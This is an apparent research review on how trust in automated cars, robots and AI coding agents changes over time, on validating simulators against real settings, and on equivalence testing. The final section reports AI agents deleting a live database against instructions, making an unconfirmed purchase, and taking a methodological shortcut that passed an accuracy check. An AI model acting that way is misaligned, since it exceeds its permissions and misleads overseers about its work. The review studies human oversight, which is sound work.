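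The experiment also shows that a first impression can fade quickly. Before the safari, half of the participants watched a video in which the robot prepared food successfully, and the other half watched it fail. Those who had seen it succeed started with an average trust of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for the others. After one imagined week, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. A study that measured trust only at the start would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect of the video. The driving experiment by Körber and colleagues may likewise overestimate the lasting effect of a favourable or cautious introduction to the car, because people drove only once after hearing it.

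### A week of simulated commuting

The pet-feeding study fit a month of decisions into one session. For *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues brought 49 drivers to a Nottingham simulator on five consecutive days. Each day the drivers made the same 30-minute commute, with about 20 minutes of automated driving in the middle. They could bring anything to pass the time, and most used their phones. The car normally gave them 60 seconds' notice before they had to take over, but on Thursday it ran into thick fog and gave them only ten seconds' notice.

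Trust was already 5.4 out of 7 on Monday and generally rose during the week, with no visible drop after the emergency. The change from Monday itself is less certain, because the significant differences that Large and colleagues report are between the last three days and Tuesday. Behaviour changed more clearly. The full account of the study, Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019), in *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, gives these figures:

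| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road while the car drove | about a third | under 20% |
| Time from the 60-second warning to both hands on the wheel | 16 s | 20 s |
| Drivers looking at the road when they took control | 45% | 80% |
| Drivers visibly startled by the handover | 53% | 12% |

Over the week, drivers paid less attention while the car was in control but became better at taking over. When they took over on Monday, they drifted more than two metres to the left on average and had not returned to their lane after ten seconds. By Thursday and Friday, they stayed in their lane. A study of Monday's drive alone would have shown drivers as more attentive and less able to take over than they were on Friday.

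Some of the improvement may come from getting used to the simulator. Every commute began with about five minutes of manual driving. If steering in those minutes improved as much over the week as steering after the handover, familiarity with the simulator would be the likely explanation. Burnett and colleagues compared steering before and after the handover only for Thursday, when drivers weaved more after taking over. This shows that the handover disrupted their steering, but doesn't explain why it improved during the week.

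### Weeks of driving on real roads

Field studies remove the unfamiliar simulator, although the car may still be new to the driver. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten people borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system controls speed and steering, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers were at first about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

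*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed those drivers as group A and added two more groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time on motorway-type roads that drivers spent eating, using a phone or doing something else with their hands and eyes.

| | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
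| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

For groups A and B, data from the first two weeks alone would have suggested that automation makes drivers more attentive, and data from the next two weeks that it makes them less attentive. But these percentages are based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from a combined total of just over half an hour with Pilot Assist across ten people.

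Group C was highly distracted from the start. These drivers had newer software, the researchers had recruited them for their motorway mileage, and their training had stressed the benefits of the automation. They also gained experience much faster, averaging two hours with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, whereas drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes in the whole month. Group C may therefore have gone through the same change within days, too early for a comparison of fortnights to detect it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that frequent driving on suitable roads led to the earlier distraction. Researchers should record hours of use or completed tasks as well as calendar time.

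The published hours may also show a novelty effect in the other direction. Across the three groups, people used Pilot Assist for 28% of their driving time in the first fortnight and 16% in the second. Most of this drop comes from group C, whose trips may have changed, but it is consistent with people trying out a new function and then using it less.

Drivers also learn how to satisfy the safeguards. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. When the car detected no steering pressure, it showed a reminder, followed by increasingly insistent alarms. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations to the louder alarms fell by 64%, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The drivers had learned how quickly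 they needed to nudge the wheel. Videos showed that they looked away from the road more often around the reminders, so a researcher who counted only the louder alarms might have wrongly thought they had become more careful.

Few accounts cover more than a month. In 2017 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described her six months with a Tesla Model S. She reported being confused about which mode the car was in and being prone to distraction. An account by one expert can reveal problems that a short experiment would miss, but not how common they are.

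### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

For software agents, the best long-term evidence comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, which then asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%.

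More automatic approval therefore need not mean less oversight. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, which does not count as an interruption, while users who have switched on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving individual actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

People may also lose little by giving up manual approval if they hardly read the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated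 check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Still, a count of manual approvals is weak evidence of how carefully people read the requests.

The rise in interruptions could also come from a shift toward automatic approval, without any increase in vigilance. Suppose users always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9%, although nobody has become more watchful in either mode. Separate rates for the two modes would show whether this happened.

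The trend can also depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Suppose beginners' turns contain ten actions on average and experienced users' turns contain 30. Interrupting 5% of beginners' turns would then mean one interruption per 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of experienced users' turns would mean one per 333. Interruptions per turn would nearly double even though interruptions per action fell. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

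The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same usage data more sceptically and concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new ones. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone.

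### What usage logs cannot show

A log shows that a user did not interrupt, but not whether she was watching. It also omits any checks she makes later in another program. Most importantly, nobody planted errors in these sessions, so researchers do not know how many mistakes there were to catch and cannot calculate a hit rate.

The experienced users in the log are also an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before. Even if no individual changed, the average would shift towards automatic approval as cautious users left. Following the same people from their first session would avoid this problem.

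Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. Software is easier to test than many other kinds of work, so people who supervise an agent in law or medicine may not change in the same way. Product changes also make comparisons over time harder. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A rise in automatic approval after that date may show only that people kept the default.

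### Designing a study around change

Familiarisation works best when it targets the particular novelty the researcher wants to remove. In the travel study, participants could first book a few trips by hand to learn the website before they use the agent. They should practise until they can book without help, since a fixed five minutes will be too short for some. If the study is about people who already use agents, participants should also practise with the agent, though every practice trip adds to the agent's record.

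Researchers can also discard the first trials, provided they decide how many before seeing the results. This makes sense if participants were still learning the controls, but not if the study is about first encounters. Participants will still remember the discarded trials, so the agent should not fail during them.

Several sessions make it possible to separate the influences that a single session mixes together. For example, a researcher could compare three groups of drivers on the fifth day of a simulator study:

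- newcomers to the simulator;
- people who have driven it manually for four days;
- people who have used its automation for four days.

The newcomers, the manual drivers and the automation users all use the automation on the fifth day. The difference between the newcomers and the manual drivers shows the effect of unfamiliar equipment. The difference between the manual drivers and the automation users combines the effects of getting used to the system and learning from its record. The researcher could separate these two effects by giving half of the automation users a car that fails during the week. A drawback of repeated visits is that people drop out. The Nottingham study lost three of its 52 drivers to simulator sickness.

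Recruiting experienced users is quicker, but they differ from newcomers in more than experience. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of Tesla drivers, found high trust in Autopilot, as one would expect from people who chose to buy the car and kept using it. Studying such people can show how current users behave, but today's beginners may not come to behave like them.

With repeated measurements, researchers can describe trust as a curve. A simple version is

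$$T_n = T_\infty - (T_\infty - T_0)\,r^n,$$

where $T_0$ is trust at the start, $T_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, $n$ is the number of sessions and $r$ is the share of the remaining gap that is left after each session. For the pet-feeding robot, a start of 5.0, a final level of 7.7 and an $r$ of 0.2 give 7.2, 7.6 and 7.7 for the three weeks without a failure. The observed values were 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8. The average of the starting value and these three weeks is 6.9, which was not the level of trust at any of the four measurements.

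The curve has three unknowns, which are where trust starts, how fast it rises and where it ends up, so a study needs at least four measurements to test whether the curve fits. A failure adds two more unknowns, the size of the drop and the speed of the recovery. Fitting the curve shows which of the first three a warning or an introduction changes. A company that wants a lasting effect needs to change the final level of trust.

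It is best to estimate a curve for each person as well as for the group, because averages can hide abrupt changes. If every participant suddenly stops checking, but each on a different day, the average number of checks will decline smoothly. Something similar may have happened with the feeding robot. In the third week, participants checked on a third of days on average. If everyone had checked at random at that rate, fewer than half of the cats would have died, but 58% did. This suggests that some people kept checking often while others had almost stopped.

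## Testing a simulator against the real setting

Repeated sessions show how people change inside a simulator, but not whether they would behave the same way outside it. The direct way to find out is to run the same study in both settings and compare the results. Researchers have done this with automated cars, a museum robot and fire alarms.

### Designing a matched comparison

Ideally, only the setting changes. Participants should meet the same events in the same order, such as a cyclist approaching as the car reaches a parked van. The automation should also make decisions the same way, which is easiest if one program controls both the real and simulated cars. If the simulated car brakes later than the real one, lower trust in it may just be a sensible response to worse driving.

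It is best to test the same people in both settings. Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones, and comparing each person with herself removes much of this variation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings in each setting and $\rho$ is the correlation between people's ratings in the two settings, the standard deviation of the individual differences is

$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

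If participants' scores in the simulator and the real setting have a correlation of 0.5, a study that puts different people in each setting needs four times as many participants in total as one that tests everyone in both to estimate the difference equally precisely.

Half of the participants should start in the simulator and half in the real setting. Trust tends to rise with experience, so otherwise the second setting might look more trustworthy only because it came second. This counterbalancing doesn't fully solve the problem if one order has a stronger effect than the other, for example if riding in a real car makes the simulator seem dull but not the reverse. Comparing only people's first sessions is a useful check. Surprises have to be tested on separate groups, because someone who has already met an unannounced fire alarm in a headset will be less surprised by one in a real corridor.

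### Two trials on a Bristol campus

Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*, recruited 46 people to ride in an automated Land Rover on campus roads and in a fixed-base simulator made from another Land Rover. The same decision software controlled both. It always gave way to approaching vehicles and used a four-second gap in traffic as its threshold for pulling out. Each circuit included seven turns at T-junctions, and participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 straight after each turn. Half started in the simulator.

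Trust averaged 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the vehicle. When the car turned left out of a side road, however, people trusted it significantly more in the simulator, by about 0.8 points judging by the published statistics. The overall averages are close because some other turns scored lower in the simulator, so their closeness does not establish absolute validity.

The simulator was also misleading about which turns people trusted most. Left turns scored higher than right turns in the simulator, but this gap was probably much smaller on the road, where left turns out of the side road scored 0.8 points lower and right turns scored about the same. A researcher with only the simulator might have wasted time trying to make the right turns more reassuring. The simulator had neither absolute nor relative validity for this comparison.

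The simulator did better at reproducing the effect of traffic. When the car turned right off the main road, people trusted it about 0.3 points more if it had first given way to an oncoming vehicle than if the road was empty. This effect appeared in both settings, but it could plausibly have been about 0.35 points larger or smaller in one than in the other. The study therefore supports relative validity in the loose sense that the effect had the same direction in both settings, but not in the stricter sense that it had the same size.

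When the car turned right out of the side road, traffic had a significant effect in the vehicle (p = 0.01) but not in the simulator (p = 0.12). This does not show that the settings differed, because two similar effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. A direct comparison of the two effects found almost no difference between them (p = 0.84).

The simulator also made some people ill. After one circuit 11% had dropped out, and after three circuits 24% had, so the direct comparison includes only 37 of the 46 people. If those who felt sick also trusted the simulated car less, losing them made the two settings look more alike than they were.

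*Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) reports a second trial in the same project, which recruited 134 people who mostly drove, cycled or walked. Because of bad weather, technical faults and scheduling problems, only 76 of them completed at least two circuits in each setting. Their average trust ratings were as follows.

| Event | Road | Simulator |
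|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing, empty | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Zebra crossing, pedestrian crossing | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Passing a parked car, nobody coming | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Passing a parked car after waiting for a cyclist | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Right turn, empty road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Right turn after waiting for a pedestrian | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Right turn after waiting for a cyclist | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Trust ratings differed significantly between the simulator and the road for only two of the seven events. One was the empty zebra crossing, which came just after the car set off and was rated lower in the simulator. The researchers saw that the simulated car's acceleration and noise slightly surprised people, and ratings for this event rose on the second circuit, so the low score seems to be an artefact of starting the simulator. Because of that low score, a pedestrian on the crossing appeared to raise trust in the simulator,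 whereas on the road a pedestrian lowered it. A longer drive before the first event might have prevented this.

The other difference is harder to dismiss. On the road, people trusted the car half a point more when it waited for an oncoming cyclist before passing the parked car, but in the simulator the cyclist did not affect trust. Parkin and colleagues suggest that seeing the car give way reassured people, but it is unclear why it reassured them only on the road. The simulator lacked even relative validity here, and a study using only the simulator would have missed the effect.

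The right turns come closest to absolute validity, with averages that differ by at most 0.2 points. Parkin and colleagues are more cautious about them because the cyclist raised trust significantly in the simulator but not on the road. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two effects, as with Morgan's right turns, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch.

Participants also experienced the car from different positions in the two settings. On the road, cyclists and pedestrians watched the car from the footway, but in the simulator they sat inside it. Drivers sat in the driver's seat in the simulator, but on the road they sat in the right-hand seat without a steering wheel, because the real car was left-hand drive and carried a safety driver. The trial found no significant evidence that the effect of the setting depended on a person's role, but there were only about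 25 people in each role.

The real setting was rather artificial in both trials. The car drove at no more than 20 mph on a campus with a safety driver on board, and in the second trial the roads were closed to the public. More importantly for research on overtrust, the automation never failed, so people who gave it 8 out of 10 were right to trust it. The trials suggest that people often judge a car that works properly similarly in a simulator and on the road, but they don't show that people would miss the same failures in both.

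### Testing for equivalence

A small study can miss a large difference between the settings, so failing to find a significant difference does not show that they match. Many validation studies nevertheless draw that conclusion. In *Virtual reality check*, 30 people toured a small art gallery with a robot guide, ten in a real room, ten in a headset and ten on a screen. Afterwards they rated how much of the time the robot seemed trustworthy, from 0 to 100%. The averages were 83.9% in the real room, 78.8% in the headset and 81.7% on the screen, with no significant difference (p = 0.51).

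With ten people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups extends in each direction by

$$2.10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.94$$

standard deviations. The standard deviation in the real and headset groups was about 10.7 points, so the interval extends about 10 points either way from the observed difference of 5. Trust could have been 15 points higher with the real robot or 5 points lower. A result this vague is compatible with a headset that works perfectly and with one that distorts trust badly.

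The researchers wanted to show that the real room and the headset gave similar results, so they counted any p-value below 0.20 as a difference, instead of the usual 0.05. This makes differences easier to find, so finding none is more informative. But with ten people per group, the test would still miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The researchers also found a difference by this standard, with people staying an average of 0.74 metres from the real robot and 0.98 metres from the virtual one on the way to the first painting (p = 0.057).

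Relying on non-significant results also rewards bad practice. Fewer participants, noisier measurements and stricter thresholds make it harder to detect a difference between the simulator and the real setting, so the simulator looks better. Arias, Mossberg and colleagues (2021) point this out in *A Study on Evacuation Behavior in Physical and Virtual Reality Experiments*. Researchers who test many outcomes should normally use a stricter threshold for each, but doing so in that study would have made the virtual building more likely to appear to match the real one.

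An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, $\Delta$, which is the largest difference between the settings that would be too small to matter. She then tests whether she can rule out a difference above $+\Delta$ and one below $-\Delta$. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between the two limits:

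$$-\Delta < (\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2) \pm t_{0.95}\,SE < +\Delta.$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages in the two settings, $SE$ is the standard error of the difference, and $t_{0.95}$ is about 1.7 in studies of this size. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% chance of error.

If the interval crosses one of the limits, the researcher cannot claim equivalence, even if the difference is not significant. A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to ignore, which often happens in very large studies.

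For the museum robot, the 90% interval runs from about −3 to +13 points, so the study shows equivalence only if we are willing to ignore a difference of more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The evidence for equivalence is much stronger for the right turns in the second Bristol trial. The published statistics imply that trust was 0.1 points higher on the road, with a 90% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the ratings are equivalent within a margin of half a point.

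### Setting the margin

The right margin of error depends on how the researcher will use the result. Suppose engineers use simulator take-over times to decide how early a car should warn its driver. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres per second, so a half-second error shifts the place where the driver takes control by about 16 metres. If the engineers already allow a safety distance of 50 metres, they may be able to accept that error, but not a two-second error.

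If the researcher only needs relative validity, the margin should apply to the difference between the effects in the two settings, and it has to be smaller than the effect under study. For the parked car in Bristol, a margin of half a point would be useless because the cyclist's whole effect was half a point, so a simulator that showed no effect could have passed. With a margin of a quarter of a point, the simulator would have to reproduce at least half of the effect.

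Some researchers set the margin at a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, such as one half. This is convenient when nobody knows how much a one-point difference on a trust scale matters, but a more varied group of participants would get a wider margin even though the consequences of a wrong answer would be the same.

It also makes little sense to require a simulator to match a real experiment more closely than a repeat of that experiment would. Arias and colleagues note that a second run of a physical experiment would not reproduce the first exactly. If two real runs typically differ by three points, the real experiment would also fail a test that allows a difference of only one point.

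Small equivalence margins require many participants. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a standard deviation when the settings truly match, a study needs about 70 people in each setting. If everyone takes part in both settings and the correlation between their two scores is 0.5, it needs about 35 people in total. Halving the margin roughly quadruples both numbers.

### Leaving when the alarm sounds

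Ratings can match even if behaviour does not, so it is useful to compare what people do. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while people were comparing pictures, supposedly for a study of attention. Half of the 150 participants were in a real laboratory and half in a copy of it inside a headset. Some were alone. Others worked beside a real or virtual person who either left when the alarm sounded or ignored it. The published statistics correspond to these numbers of people who walked to the exit:

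| | Real room | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17 of 25 (68%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| With someone who left | 23 of 25 (92%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| With someone who ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 (12%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

The order of the three conditions was the same in both settings, so the headset had relative validity in the loose sense. It clearly lacked absolute validity, since using it to estimate how many people leave when alone would have given about half the true figure.

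A bystander who left raised the share of participants leaving by 24 percentage points in both the real room and the headset. A bystander who stayed lowered it by 56 points in the real room but only 12 in the headset. This may be partly because few people left the virtual room to begin with, so the share could not have fallen by more than 36 points. The virtual bystander may also have been less persuasive because participants knew they were seeing a recording.

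Participants' beliefs about the alarm probably explain much of the difference between the settings. Only 20% of those in the real room thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 68% of those in the headset, although nearly everyone in both groups called it realistic. Kinateder and Warren observe that anyone who believed the fire was real should have taken off the headset and left the building, and nobody did, so even the participants who walked to the virtual exit were going along with the simulation. Researchers should therefore ask participants whether they thought an event was part of the study, as well as whether it looked realistic.

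### A headset, a projection room and a hotel

Arias and colleagues compared three versions of an evacuation from the sixteenth floor of a Stockholm hotel. One took place in the hotel, one in virtual reality with a headset, and an earlier one in a room with the virtual hotel projected on its walls and floor. A recorded voice announced a fire and said people could use the elevators to escape. The researchers noted whether people first chose the elevators or the stairs.

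| Chose the stairs first | Hotel | Headset | Projection room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom near the elevators | 0% | 6% | 40% |
| Bedroom near the stairs | 9% | 16% | not tested |

The headset gave results much closer to the hotel's than the projection room did. Arias and colleagues suspect the controls caused this difference. People wearing the headset turned their bodies to look around, but those in the projection room had to turn with a hand controller. Many found this difficult and may have stuck with whichever direction they first took. Validating one type of immersive virtual reality equipment therefore does not validate another. The three experiments also took place in different years with different volunteers, which could account for some of the difference.

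Exit choice did not differ significantly between the headset and the hotel, but equivalence is again uncertain. Across both bedrooms, 11% of people chose the stairs in the headset and 5% in the hotel. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points lower in the headset to 17 points higher. Moving the bedroom closer to the stairs raised their use by 9 or 10 points in each setting, but so few people chose the stairs that this only hints at relative validity.

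People also took a similar time to leave the bedroom, averaging 32 seconds in the headset and 35 in the hotel, but the delays had different causes. These averages exclude one guest who stayed for 12 minutes until told to leave. In the hotel, some people gathered their belongings or put on their shoes. In the headset, some struggled with the door handle, and people who probably didn't speak Swedish waited for the message in English. Among likely Swedish speakers, the median time in the headset was about 25 seconds, so the times might not have matched if everyone there had spoken Swedish, as everyone in the hotel did.

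Eye tracking showed a difference between the headset and the hotel that exit choices did not. Among people whose bedroom was near the stairs, 74% looked at the sign pointing to the elevators in the headset, compared with 41% in the hotel. This may be because the virtual signs looked brighter, because people found it harder to keep their bearings in the headset, or because the two experiments used different software to identify glances. In studies of evacuation robots, people may therefore notice exit signs in a headset that they would miss in a building.

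Participants were poor judges of how realistically they had behaved. More than half of those who wore the headset said that in a real fire they would have gone straight to the stairs, but in the actual hotel all but two people tried the elevators first. Researchers therefore cannot validate a simulator by asking people whether they would have acted the same way in reality.

### Taking back control in a simulator and a Tesla

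*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) compared drivers in a simulator with drivers of a Tesla Model S on public roads. The car prompted them to take over when there was no emergency, with no time limit. When the 26 simulator drivers had nothing else to do, they took a median of about 4.5 seconds, with a range of 2 to almost 26 seconds.

Drivers' times for taking control and for handing it to the car correlated strongly between the simulator and the Tesla. This was the main reason for considering the simulator valid. However, the 12 Tesla drivers had not driven the simulator, so the correlation cannot show that drivers who were slow in one setting were also slow in the other. It compares two distributions, presumably by pairing the fastest times with the fastest and the slowest with the slowest. Two lists sorted this way nearly always correlate strongly. If the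 simulator times were 3, 4 and 6 seconds and the road times were 6, 8 and 12, the correlation would be perfect, even though drivers took twice as long on the road.

A correlation of this kind shows that the distributions have similar shapes, but not that the times are equal. Testing whether they are equal requires estimating the difference between typical times, with an interval around it, and the same difference for the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. The drivers also differed in preparation, since those in the Tesla had taken extra training for insurance reasons and had used driver assistance before. If experience made them faster and real traffic made them more careful, the two effects could partly cancel out.

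### The wider record

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* examined 44 studies that compared a simulator directly with driving on the road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third. More realistic equipment did not reliably produce more valid results, which is another reason to test a simulator rather than assume it is valid because it is realistic.

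These figures don't give the odds that any particular trust study is valid. The review covered measures such as speed, lane position and driving errors, and a simulator that is valid for these may not be valid for trust. If some of the studies treated a non-significant difference as a match, the true success rate may be lower than half. Wynne and colleagues ask researchers to report more about their simulators, virtual roads and statistics, which would make such problems easier to spot.

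People's understanding of a robot may carry over from simulation to the real setting more easily than their trust in it. Robinette, Wagner and Howard, in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, asked people to interpret instructions that a guide robot gave through its movements, arms or a display. One group of 64 watched a simulated robot, another 64 watched videos of a real one, and 48 saw the robot in person. For all but one of the robot designs, people understood the instructions about equally well in each setting. This suggests that engineers can test a robot's signals on a screen first. But people may understand an instruction and still decide not to follow it, so these results don't show whether trust carries over too.

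### Comparing responses to a failure

The automation did not fail in any of these comparisons or in the virtual reality replication with an evacuation robot. To find out whether overtrust in a simulator matches overtrust in the real setting, researchers would have to stage the same failure in both. They might have a car fail to slow down for a foam obstacle on a closed track, then reproduce the track, the obstacle and the failure in the simulator.

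Such a study would be expensive, because it needs separate groups and each participant provides only one result. Suppose half of the drivers intervene in both settings. The researchers would need about 430 people in each setting to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. With a margin of 20 points, they would need about 110 in each.

Relative validity is a weaker requirement, but it takes even more people to demonstrate. To check whether a warning helps equally in both settings, researchers need a group with the warning and a group without it in each setting. The estimated difference between the two effects is also less certain than an estimate of a single difference between settings. With the same margin, the study needs about four times as many people in total, or almost 900 for a margin of 20 points.

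A smaller study could compare something each participant does many times, such as looking up at the road while the car drives. If people look up much less often in the simulator than on the track, the simulator probably exaggerates how many would miss a failure. Even if they look up equally often, they might still notice different things in the two settings.

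## Do the findings carry over to supervising AI agents?

Results from a valid driving simulator apply to real driving, but they may not apply to supervising an AI agent that books travel. No experiment appears to have tested this by having the same people supervise both an automated car and an AI agent. For now, researchers have to judge whether the results carry over by how similar the two tasks are.

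### Cars, guide robots and software agents

| | Automated car | Guide robot in an evacuation | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible a failure is | Usually visible through the windscreen | Getting lost is visible, a bad choice of exit may not be | Often hidden in a plausible result |
| Time to react | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to days, often with no signal |
| Reversibility | None after a crash | Sometimes possible to turn back | Easy for a draft, hard for a sent email or deleted data |
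| Bodily risk to the supervisor | High on a road | High in a real fire | Usually none |
| Could the person do the task alone? | Yes | Usually, by following exit signs | Sometimes, and often slowly |
| How the system explains itself | Icons and alarms | Gestures, lights or speech | A fluent account of its own work |
| Systems per supervisor | One | One | One to dozens |

The visibility of failures probably matters most. A driver who looks up sees the barrier and knows what to do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a supervisor needs to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to step in before the harm is done. A windscreen, a brake pedal and some driving experience give a driver most of this. An agent's supervisor may have little more than a stop button, which doesn't help if they can't tell when to press it.

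Take-over times also have no counterpart in most agent work. A take-over request gives the driver a few seconds to react, starting at a moment the researcher can identify. An employee can study an itinerary for as long as she likes, but nothing tells her that it contains an error. The exception is when an agent is about to do something irreversible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database against its instructions, and an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

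Supervising AI agents is easier to study in simulation than driving because an office worker who approves bookings faces no bodily risk, whereas a driving simulator cannot reproduce a driver's fear of injury. A sandboxed study with realistic stakes and workload can therefore resemble the real job more closely than a driving simulator resembles motorway driving. However, agent supervisors need some other reason to stay watchful, since they lack the fear that motivates drivers.

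Car research also offers little evidence about how people divide attention between several machines. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, a practitioner describes an AI system that can propose so many code changes, dozens a day, that a person eventually "just rubber-stamps a bunch" of them. Someone who supervises 12 agents and spends two minutes on each in turn can check any one of them only once every 24 minutes. If she neglects an agent, that may show only that she was busy with the other 11.

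### Why the findings might transfer

People learn from a machine's successes, whatever kind of machine it is. They checked the pet-feeding robot less after each good week, and experienced Claude Code users let it run without manual approval more often than beginners do. But this learning is useful only if the machine's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this by giving an agent the same task several times. If it succeeds in a share $p$ of the attempts, its consistency on that task is

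$$(2p-1)^2.$$

Trust that grows with success may be less justified for AI agents than for a car that handles the same junction the same way every day, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Suppose one agent always books flights correctly and always gets visa rules wrong, while another gets each kind of task right half the time at random. With equal numbers of flight and visa tasks, both succeed 50% of the time, but the first agent has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. A supervisor can learn to check the first agent's work on visa rules, but she can't learn from experience which of the second agent's results to check. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy.

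Attention also tends to fade when little goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how people who oversee AI-built software drift from approving each action to watching actions as they happen, and finally to reading a summary afterwards. It attributes this drift to complacency and to speed, since a company will see human approval as a bottleneck if the AI can repair a security flaw in seconds. It also cites Bainbridge's observation from four decades ago that, ironically, as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, so they are out of practice when they do, and the cases left to them are the hardest.

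People defer to software as well as to robots. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. They were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had made it. Unlike the volunteers in the smoky building, these teachers were experts at the task and had no alarm rushing them. However, grading a piece of work is closer to giving advice than to carrying out a long task.

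If these habits carry over, people should catch a smaller share of an agent's errors after a long run of good work than at the beginning, even when the errors are equally easy to see.

### Errors that look like good work

The main reason to doubt that the findings carry over is that an agent's error often looks like a correct result. Passi and Singh saw this during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. The researchers describe three ways to oversee agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent beforehand.

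In one audit, the agent had analysed how fast fruit flies walked when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to walk at about the average speed, so the figures fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's method. With a different batch of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

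This case also shows a problem with scoring experiments by the final answer. A reviewer who rejected the fly analysis would have been right about the method, but the experimenter would have recorded the rejection as a false alarm because the figures were acceptable. Experimenters studying scientific or legal work therefore need to define in advance which methods count as errors.

The monitoring example concerned when a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check misses a common mistake in passing data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that forgets the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible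 because the legs still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment.

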